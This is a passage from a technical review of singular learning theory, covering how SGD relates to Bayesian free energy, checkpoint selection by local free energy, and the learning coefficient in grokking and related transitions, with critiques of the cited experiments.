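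SGD's lead shrinks with more images mostly because both methods make fewer errors. Their relative performance barely changes. A typical solution makes on average 1.52 times as many test errors as SGD with 30 images, 1.47 times as many with 300 and 1.45 times as many with 600. Pakman and colleagues interpret the shrinking lead as a transition from a regime where the optimiser matters most to one where the architecture does, but these ratios suggest a more cautious reading.

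A constant ratio would still be useful for free energy. If SGD always made two thirds as many errors as a typical solution, the two learning curves would have the same exponent, so a bound that followed the slope of one would also follow the slope of the other. This may partly explain why the evidence bound reproduces the slopes of real learning curves. However, three training-set sizes are too few to establish that the ratio is constant, and it varied between architectures. At 600 images, it was 1.8 for the wider network on MNIST and 1.4 for the base network.

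Width again helped SGD more than random sampling. Doubling the hidden layer raised the typical accuracy by at most 2.4 points and SGD's by 2 to 7.5 points. Ranking these architectures by their typical solutions would therefore underestimate the value of width, as in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

SGD's lead does not seem to come from the random choice of batches. Pakman and colleagues also trained the networks on the whole training set at every step, which removes this randomness, and the average accuracy was higher than with small batches in 16 of the 18 cases. The bias towards better solutions must then come mainly from following the gradient or from the starting point.

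The density of solutions also became more sharply peaked as the training set grew. Nearly all the networks that fitted 600 images had almost the same test accuracy, so a single accuracy describes them well. But the experiment does not show how rare SGD's solutions are, because the windows did not reach SGD's accuracy. For the base network on 300 MNIST images, they covered test accuracies from 62% to 72%, while SGD reached 78.3%. The relative volume at 78.3% would indicate how strongly training departs from the posterior, which is the factor needed to extend the evidence bound to SGD.

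### Is training-set size the explanation?

Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical solutions with 250 MNIST images, while Pakman and colleagues found that SGD did clearly better with 300, so training-set size alone cannot explain why their results differ. The experiments differ much more in the number of images per weight, which was 0.7 in the first and 0.004 or less in the second. That cannot be the whole explanation either, because typical solutions matched Adam in the regression network with a million weights and 250 data points.

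The studies also define a solution differently. Peleg and Hein and Pakman and colleagues accept any network that labels the training set correctly, even if some images are barely on the right side of the boundary. Yang and colleagues select networks by their training loss and limit the size of the weights. A network with limited weights can reach a very low loss only if it separates the classes by a clear margin. Peleg and Hein found that SGD's solutions have larger margins than guessed ones, so selecting by loss may remove many of the solutions that generalise poorly and lower the average in the other experiments. Nobody has tested this by applying both definitions to the same network.

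This difference matters for F because the ordinary posterior also depends on the loss. Results for an all-or-nothing likelihood may underestimate how well a posterior based on the log loss generalises.

These density-of-states experiments all used networks far smaller than modern ones. The largest network had about a million continuous weights and was trained on 250 points. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their binary networks differ from typical models with continuous weights. For a large language model trained from scratch, the typical test loss at a given training loss is unknown.

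### The noise temperature of SGD

The other way to connect SGD with free energy is to ask whether its long-run distribution over weights resembles the posterior. Suppose that L is the average training loss, η the learning rate (the step size), B the batch size, and σ² the variance of one example's gradient in each direction. The random choice of batch adds noise with variance η²σ²/B to every step. A Langevin sampler that draws weights in proportion to exp(−L/T) adds noise with variance 2ηT. Equating the two gives

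T = ησ² / (2B)

The ordinary posterior is proportional to exp(−nL) times the prior, so its temperature on this scale is 1/n. SGD would match it, apart from the prior, if nησ²/(2B) equalled 1.

Samuel Smith and Quoc Le used this kind of argument in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). Their noise scale is approximately ηn/B, which is the same expression without the gradient variance and the factor of ½. With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, the noise scale is about 39. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves it unchanged.

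The calculation assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which is false even in simple models. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the variance of the gradient in each direction equals the curvature h of the loss, as in the derivation of Takeuchi's criterion. For a small learning rate η and batch size B, the weights under SGD then have variance η/(2B) in every direction, whereas under the posterior they have variance 1/(nh).

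| Curvature h | Variance under SGD | Variance under the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |

With the learning rate, batch size and number of examples given above, SGD's variance is about 20 times too large in the steep direction and 500 times too small in the shallow one, so no single temperature could correct both. Scherlis and Belrose also say that SGD does not follow the posterior inside a basin whose curvature is uneven, which is why they prefer the version of the volume hypothesis that compares whole basins.

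They also suggest that Adam should be less Bayesian than SGD, because adaptive optimisers partly compensate for differences in how strongly each weight affects the function. That would undo some of the advantage that simple functions get from filling more of weight space, and could explain why these optimisers often generalise worse.

### Comparing the functions that SGD and the posterior find

Comparing functions avoids the details of individual weights. In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Chris Mingard and colleagues compared how often training finds a given function with that function's posterior probability, and found a strong correlation. Scherlis and Belrose cite this as evidence that SGD may be an approximate Bayesian sampler whose prior is the distribution of randomly initialised networks.

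Peleg and Hein object that the approximation behind this comparison requires infinitely wide networks. The result is also compatible with their own. When probabilities range over many orders of magnitude, they can be strongly correlated even if SGD favours better functions by a moderate factor each time, and that preference could noticeably reduce the average test error.

### SGD as diffusion over a fractal surface

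Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to describe SGD's departure from the posterior with the local learning coefficient λ. A randomly moving particle in open space travels a distance proportional to the square root of time. Late in training, the weights move more slowly than this. Hennick and De Baerdemacker compare them to a particle diffusing through a porous material, where λ describes how much low-loss space there is and a second number, the spectral dimension dₛ, describes how quickly SGD can reach it. The distance travelled after t steps is then proportional to

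t^(dₛ/(2λ))

For a language model with about a million weights, λ was 32 and dₛ was 21.4, giving an exponent of 0.33. Ten times as many steps therefore take the weights 2.1 times as far, compared with 3.2 times for ordinary diffusion. For the image network ResNet18, the exponent was only 0.004, so the weights had almost stopped moving.

The formula's very close fit to the measured distances is weak evidence for the role of λ, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculated dₛ from the same distances. The fit shows only that distance follows a power law. When dₛ is measured this way, their prediction that it never exceeds λ is also just equivalent to predicting an exponent of at most one half. Measuring dₛ independently would provide a much stronger test.

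Their theory also predicts SGD's long-run distribution within a region where λ is constant. It is proportional to exp(−L/T), where T depends on λ, dₛ and a length scale ξ:

T ∝ ξ^(2 − 2λ/dₛ)

The distribution of SGD's solutions is therefore a tempered version of the posterior, with a temperature that varies from region to region. To test this, many small networks were trained with SGD to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. Their solutions were grouped into clusters and compared with SGLD samples from the posterior. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did. After correction with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions over clusters almost agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

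They chose ξ by comparing the theoretical distribution with SGD's, so part of the agreement comes from fitting. The value of ξ also determines the direction of the correction. Regions with a lower λ have a higher temperature if ξ is above 1 and a lower temperature if it is below 1. The experiment shows that one adjustable number can reconcile SGD with the posterior on a toy problem, but not that anyone could predict this number for a new network.

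### SGD as an ideal gas

Several researchers describe SGD as minimising a free energy. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that, at a fixed learning rate, SGD minimises U − TS, where U is the average training loss, S is the entropy of the distribution of weights, and T rises with the learning rate. This quantity has the same form as the variational free energy, but its minimum is the Bayesian posterior only if the temperature and the prior also match.

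Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics…*, work out this idea for networks whose normalisation layers make the overall scale of the weights irrelevant. In such a network the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector, so every noisy step makes the vector longer. Weight decay makes it shorter. With weight decay of strength κ, d weights and equal noise in all directions, the two effects balance at a radius r given by

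r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1) / (2κ)

Here σ² is the variance of the batch gradient for weights of length 1. The direction of the weights then follows exp(−L/T), with

T = √( ηκσ² / (2(d − 1)) )

Quadrupling the learning rate doubles the temperature and makes the weight vector √2 times as long. With κ as the pressure p and r²/2 as the volume V, the two formulas combine into the ideal gas law, pV = RT, where R = (d − 1)/2.

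They tested the theory on CIFAR-10 with a narrow ResNet-18 of 43,692 weights. The measured radius followed the formula closely except when the learning rate and weight decay were large. They also confirmed a relation between the entropy and the two settings:

∂S/∂log η − ∂S/∂log κ = (d − 1)/2

After smoothing, the two sides differed by at most about 3%. This agreement is less independent of the radius formula than it appears, because the entropy contains the term (d − 1) log r, and substituting the formula for r there already gives the whole right-hand side. The rest of the relation requires only that the entropy of the weights' direction depend on η and κ through their product.

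Neither test shows that SGD samples according to the training loss. Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain that with the uneven noise of a real network, an unknown function of the weights replaces the loss in the exponent. This function can be very different from the loss. In the two-direction example above, SGD behaves as though the loss were equally curved in both directions. SGD then minimises a different free energy from the Bayesian one, even at the right temperature.

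The experiment also gave SGD far more time than usual to settle. Each network trained at a constant learning rate for a million steps, or about 2,560 passes through the training images. Ordinary training lowers the learning rate as it proceeds and stops much sooner, so the solution it reaches may still depend on the initial weights.

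## Does the free energy around one trained network predict its later performance?

The free energy of a whole model class cannot help anyone choose between two trained copies of one architecture, because it is the same for both. The local free energy around a solution w* can. For large n it is approximately

F(w*) ≈ nL(w*) + λ(w*) log n

where L(w*) is the training loss per example and λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient. A developer who has trained a network on a broad data set may have many checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and want the one that will adapt best to a new task. Munn and Wei (2025), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, propose to rank them by local free energy.

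### Higher loss with a lower coefficient

Suppose a network has two solutions. Solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 100, and solution B has a loss of 0.12 and a coefficient of 40.

| Examples | F near A | F near B | Lower F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 791 | 396 | B |
| 10,000 | 1,921 | 1,568 | B |
| 31,000 | 4,134 | 4,134 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 11,151 | 12,461 | A |

Each new example adds 0.02 more to B's total loss than to A's, while A's extra complexity penalty, 60 log n, grows more and more slowly. B therefore has the lower free energy when there is little data, but A does once there is enough.

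A becomes the better predictor much earlier. If 0.10 and 0.12 are also the expected losses at the two solutions, the posterior average near each has an expected loss of about L + λ/n on the next example, which is lower for A from 3,000 examples onwards. Between 3,000 and 31,000 examples, the worse predictor has the lower local free energy, which is the catch-up phenomenon within a single network.

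### Two free energies for one checkpoint

Munn and Wei study fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one data set continues training on a second, usually smaller one. They divide the network into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, the last layer, which turns the features into class scores. Fine-tuning attaches a new head with random weights and changes the backbone only slightly.

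Let K¹(w) be the average KL divergence of the network's label probabilities from the true ones on the new task, and m the number of fine-tuning examples. The downstream free energy of a checkpoint is

F_down(w*) = −log ∫ exp(−mK¹(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral is over backbones within a fixed distance of the checkpoint's backbone, with the head unchanged. The free energy is low if many of these backbones suit the new task. Because K¹ is an expected loss, the integral is not the marginal likelihood of any particular data set.

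Developers often do not know the new task in advance. The pretraining free energy replaces mK¹(w) with nβ times the average loss on the n pretraining examples, over the same region:

F_pre(w*) = −log ∫ exp(−nβK̂⁰(w)) φ(w) dw

K̂⁰ is the training loss minus a constant that does not depend on the weights.

### The proposition that joins them

Let K⁰ be the expected counterpart of K̂⁰, and let λ⁰ and λ¹ be the checkpoint's local learning coefficients on the old and new tasks. Let M be the largest factor by which any labelled example is more probable in the new task than in pretraining. Munn and Wei's proposition is

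K¹(w¹) + λ¹ (log m)/m ≤ M K⁰(w*) + D + λ⁰ (log m)/m

Here w¹ is the best set of weights for the new task near the checkpoint, and D is an average log ratio between the two tasks' label probabilities. The left-hand side is the leading part of the downstream free energy, per example. On the right, D is the same for every checkpoint, so Munn and Wei choose the checkpoint with the lowest value of

M m K⁰(w*) + λ⁰ log m

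A larger M gives more weight to the loss. If we replace n with the fine-tuning sample size m in the example above, this rule selects B for m up to 31,000 when M is 1, but only up to about 2,300 when M is 10.

The proposition has three conditions. First, the checkpoint and the best pretraining weights in its neighbourhood must be local minima of the expected pretraining loss. Second, λ¹ must be no larger than λ⁰, which nobody can check without data from the new task. Third, M must be finite, so pretraining must include every kind of example that the new task contains. Munn and Wei give pretraining on horses and fine-tuning on cars as a case where M is infinite.

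The proof also needs a condition that the proposition leaves out. It replaces a ratio of probabilities with its maximum, M, inside an average whose terms can be negative, and this step can fail when the label probabilities change. Suppose two labels are equally common in pretraining, the network always gives them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and their frequencies in the new task are 0.9 and 0.1. If the weights cannot alter these predictions, both coefficients are zero. The left-hand side of the inequality is then 0.55 and the right-hand side is 0.40, so the inequality is false. The step is valid if the inputs change but each input keeps the same label probabilities, as in one of Munn and Wei's examples.

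Even if the inequality were correct, free energy would not fully determine the accuracy of a fine-tuned network. For the posterior average after fine-tuning, Munn and Wei give an expected error of about K¹(w¹) + λ¹/m, which is below the free energy per example once m is at least 3. For one network drawn from that posterior, the error also includes ν¹/m, where ν¹ is the singular fluctuation, which their criterion does not control. They acknowledge that they have no direct link between free energy and accuracy for ordinary fine-tuning.

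### The experiments with ResNet-18

Munn and Wei used CIFAR-FS, which splits the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, each with 600 images, into 64 for pretraining, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the 64 pretraining classes by SGD and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum (the share of each step that carries over to the next). They estimated the pretraining free energy with a local version of WBIC, using SGLD to sample around each checkpoint.

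They then fine-tuned each checkpoint in two ways, each for 100 steps. The first used 80% of the images from all 20 test classes (9,600 images). The second was a five-shot task with five images from each of five classes, and they averaged the accuracy over 100 such tasks.

Larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum lowered the estimated free energy and raised the accuracy after fine-tuning. The training loss often reached nearly the same value in every run, so it could not distinguish the checkpoints. Repeating the experiment with the network VGG-16 on mini-ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, gave similar results.

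For ResNet-18, Munn and Wei also compared free energy with geometric complexity, which measures how steeply the network's output changes with its input, and neural collapse, which measures how tightly the features of each class cluster. The table gives each measure's correlation with accuracy. A correlation near −1 means that low values of the measure go with high accuracy.

| Measure at the checkpoint | Accuracy after full fine-tuning | Five-shot accuracy |
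|---|---|---|
| Free energy | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| Neural collapse | −0.63 | −0.19 |

The correlations come from 85 checkpoints, which cover only 17 combinations of settings with five random seeds each. If only the combinations count as independent observations, the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.82 is about −0.93 to −0.56. This interval includes the correlations for the other two measures, so the first column does not show that free energy is a better predictor. For the five-shot result, the interval is −0.96 to −0.72, which excludes the correlations for both other measures.

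### Other explanations for the correlation

A higher learning rate, a smaller batch and higher momentum all increase the noise in SGD. Munn and Wei changed one of these settings at a time, so their 17 combinations lie roughly along a single scale from low to high noise. Anything that noise changes would therefore correlate with accuracy in this experiment, whether or not it helps a network adapt. The noise scale can be calculated from the settings without sampling, but Munn and Wei did not include it in the comparison.

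Batch size also changed how many times the networks trained on each image. Every network in that part of the experiment trained for 50,000 steps, which is about 670 passes through the pretraining images with batches of 512 and about 21 with batches of 16. Training on each image hundreds of times may worsen transfer for reasons unrelated to local volume.

It is also unclear which part of the free energy predicts later performance, because the comparison doesn't include training loss alone or the coefficient alone. With 38,400 pretraining images, a difference of 0.01 in training loss changes the free energy as much as a difference of 36 in the coefficient. A more demanding test would vary only the random seed and check whether the estimate predicts which networks transfer best.

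The theory doesn't cover the experiment either. The 20 test classes do not appear among the 64 pretraining classes, so M is infinite by the same reasoning as for horses and cars. Pretraining on more classes than the new task contains doesn't make M finite if the new ones are missing, although Munn and Wei argue that it makes the result relevant. The large-sample formula is also unsuitable for 25 examples, where the five-shot correlation was strongest. If λ¹ were 1,000, the formula would give an expected error of at least 40, while random guessing among five classes has a log loss of 1.6.

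Munn and Wei say free energy is challenging to calculate for models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights, and suggest adjusting training settings that are known to lower it instead of measuring it. Choosing between checkpoints is a real problem for language models. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained 50 versions of a language model with a billion weights, varying the training objective and data, among other things. Perplexity, the standard measure of pretraining loss, was a misleading guide to which of two versions would do better after fine-tuning. Other measures from pretraining cut the error rate of these predictions by more than half. Because the models differ by more than the noise of SGD, a collection like this would be a much better test of free energy.

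### A bound that does not need the posterior

The local learning coefficient in general lacks an established link to ordinary training, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) also notes. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) begins to address this problem with two theorems that do not involve a posterior.

At a local minimum of the expected loss, the matrix of second derivatives has rank at most 2λ(w*), where λ(w*) is the local learning coefficient. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upwards to second order, so a small coefficient guarantees that there are few such directions. However, a low rank does not guarantee a small coefficient. If the loss is the sum of the fourth powers of 100 weights, the rank at the minimum is 0 but the coefficient is 25.

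The second theorem is closer to generalisation. It bounds the covering number, which is how many reference functions one needs so that every loss function near a solution lies within a distance τ of one of them. The fewer there are, the less the training loss can differ from the expected loss anywhere in that neighbourhood. Muta and Imaizumi prove that the covering number is at most

(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

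for constants C and ρ and any τ above ρ. If the expression in brackets were 10 and λ were 50, then 10¹⁰⁰ reference functions would be enough, regardless of how many weights the network had. This applies to any training method that ends in the neighbourhood.

The result assumes that the network can represent the truth exactly and that its loss is analytic. The number of weights could still affect C, and the bound holds only for τ above ρ, so it cannot describe arbitrarily small differences. The result gives a reason to expect a connection between λ and the test error of trained networks, but it does not give a number to compare with a measured error.

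### Grokking and the preferred basin

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Ben Cullen and colleagues, March 2026) explains grokking, the abrupt late rise in test accuracy, as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising basin, both of which fit the training data. The generalising basin has a lower learning coefficient, so it has lower free energy when the losses are equal.

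The number of examples stays fixed during grokking, so the crossover in the table of solutions A and B does not apply. The generalising basin has the higher posterior probability throughout training, and SGD moves the network into it from the memorising basin. Free energy shows which basin is more probable but not when SGD will reach it, and Cullen and colleagues make the same distinction. The memorising network resembles the metastable student in the binary perceptron.

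Cullen and colleagues studied addition modulo a prime p, in which a network receives two numbers and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Their network has K hidden units that square their inputs. They derived the coefficient for two stages of training. In the early stage, the first layer stays close to its random starting weights and only the output layer learns. In the late stage, each hidden unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to the coefficient, because it has 3p weights and one direction among them is only a rescaling. The table gives the results for p = 53 and K = 1,024.

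| Solution | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower limit | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorising, upper limit | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising, general case | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The proposed explanation requires the generalising solution to have the lower coefficient, but these values give it the higher one. Cullen and colleagues note that the last formula is a reference value, and that K should be replaced by a smaller number if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units. That number would have to be at most 343 for the generalising coefficient to fall below the upper limit for memorising, and at most 35 for it to fall below the lower limit. The two formulas also describe different sets of free weights, because the memorising one freezes the first layer. Freeing that layer could raise the memorising coefficient.

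The late-stage formula cannot be exact at this width. It counts 161,792 independent directions that change the network's outputs, but there are only 148,877 outputs, 53 for each of the 53² possible inputs. The derivation also requires that different quadratic functions give different values somewhere on the data, but they can agree on every input when the inputs are pairs of whole numbers. The claim that grokking lowers the coefficient therefore depends on the measurements.

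### Did the coefficient move first?

Cullen and colleagues used only the training data to estimate the coefficient throughout training in 100 runs with different random seeds. On average, the estimate peaked before test accuracy jumped. It fell during the jump, while training accuracy stayed almost constant, and kept falling after both accuracies had levelled off.

The estimated coefficient peaked before test accuracy improved, but an observer could recognise the peak only after the estimate had started to fall, when test accuracy was already rising. The paper also tracked the trace of the Hessian, a simple measure of total curvature. The trace peaked and fell at about the same times as the coefficient, and the two diverged only after grokking, when the trace rose again. During the transition, the coefficient therefore added little information beyond ordinary curvature.

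Higher learning rates led to lower peaks and to shorter delays between fitting the training set and generalising. Cullen and colleagues describe this connection as an interpretation, not a derivation of how SGD behaves. It has the same weakness as the fine-tuning experiments, because the learning rate can affect the peak and the delay independently.

An earlier project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023), compared networks trained on modular addition with networks trained on a random operation that they could only memorise. As theory predicts, the estimated coefficient grew linearly with the prime modulus p for the networks that generalised and roughly quadratically for those that memorised. For the same architecture, it was also higher in the networks that memorised. It barely depended on how many separate circuits for addition a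 network had learned, which ranged from four to seven at the largest prime.

This is good evidence that the estimate distinguishes learning a rule from storing a table. But the two groups learned different data, so this is not a comparison of two solutions to the same training set. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that the coefficient grew more slowly than the size of the network as width increased, whereas Cullen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though networks of every width generalised. If Cullen and colleagues are right, a higher coefficient in a wider network does not indicate worse test accuracy.

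Panickssery and Vaintrob reported that estimates made during training tracked the test loss and reflected the shift from memorising to generalising. A reader replied that the curve of these estimates did not show where generalisation began, and that its steeper rise could simply be a result of the falling training loss.

### Mixed and null results

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tried to predict how long grokking takes. The approach is based on the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier it must cross. Lakkapragada had no estimate of the barrier, so he used the total change in free energy between the memorising and generalising networks instead.

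Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the time to grok fell as the measured drop in free energy increased, but the fitted line explained little of the variation (its R² was low). Lakkapragada considers the negative slope consistent with the hypothesis, although the formula as printed implies a positive one. In a second test, on 60 very small networks that pass through several distinct stages, the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive. Neither test is strong evidence for or against the Arrhenius idea itself, because the total change in free energy does not measure the height of the barrier.

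A footnote in the same paper reports a clearer failure. On a task of fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorised the data had a lower coefficient than a linear model of sine and cosine waves that generalised. The ReLU network had so many redundant weights that its loss was flat in most directions. The coefficient therefore cannot be used to rank networks with different architectures by test error, at least not without accounting for their losses.

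Lakkapragada also estimated λ for polynomial models, where the true value is half the number of coefficients. The estimates were too low, and lower still when the inputs covered a narrower range. The paper attributes this to different polynomials agreeing on a limited range of inputs, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. A likelier cause is that the sampler undercounts very shallow directions. For inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean square of x²⁰ is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so changing its coefficient barely changes the loss.

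*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) explains the delay in grokking without comparing basins. In its model, the network quickly fits the training data with features that do not carry over to new examples, while the weight on the useful feature grows slowly and affects test accuracy only much later. The delay can occur without weight decay. The paper also points out that explaining why training loss stays flat does not by itself explain why test performance stays poor after training accuracy is high. A falling coefficient is compatible with both this account and the one based on basins, so measuring it does not show which is correct.

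### When performance improves and the coefficient rises

Some networks generalise well early in training and less well later, the reverse of grokking. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, on short sequences of input–output pairs. Each sequence followed one of M linear rules, and the network had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. For intermediate values of M, the networks first approximated ridge regression, a general method that works for any linear rule. Later they switched to a solution specialised for the M rules in the training data, and their loss on new rules rose.

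Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing tradeoff between loss and complexity, as in the example with solutions A and B. The general method has a higher loss on the training rules but a lower local learning coefficient, so the tradeoff favours it early in training and the specialised method later. Their estimates of the coefficient supported this account. The account assumes, by analogy and without proof, that more training steps act like more data.

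The final network did worse on sequences that followed new rules but better on new sequences that followed the training rules, for which the specialised method is optimal. Free energy concerns data from the same source as the training set, so the later solution is better by that standard. Stopping training earlier would have produced a network that handled unfamiliar rules better.

Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, shows a similar pattern. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to this setting and tested it in a simple grid world. Regret, the shortfall in reward compared with the best possible behaviour, fell in sharp steps while the coefficient rose, which the paper calls "opposing staircases".

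The coefficient fell as modular-addition networks improved but rose as the grid-world agents improved, so its direction alone cannot predict performance. A prediction also requires the loss and the sample size, which determines how much weight the loss and the coefficient each get. In nearly all of these studies, researchers matched changes in the coefficient to events they already knew about. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of interpretability research, makes the same criticism of work on transformers and says that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it occurred.
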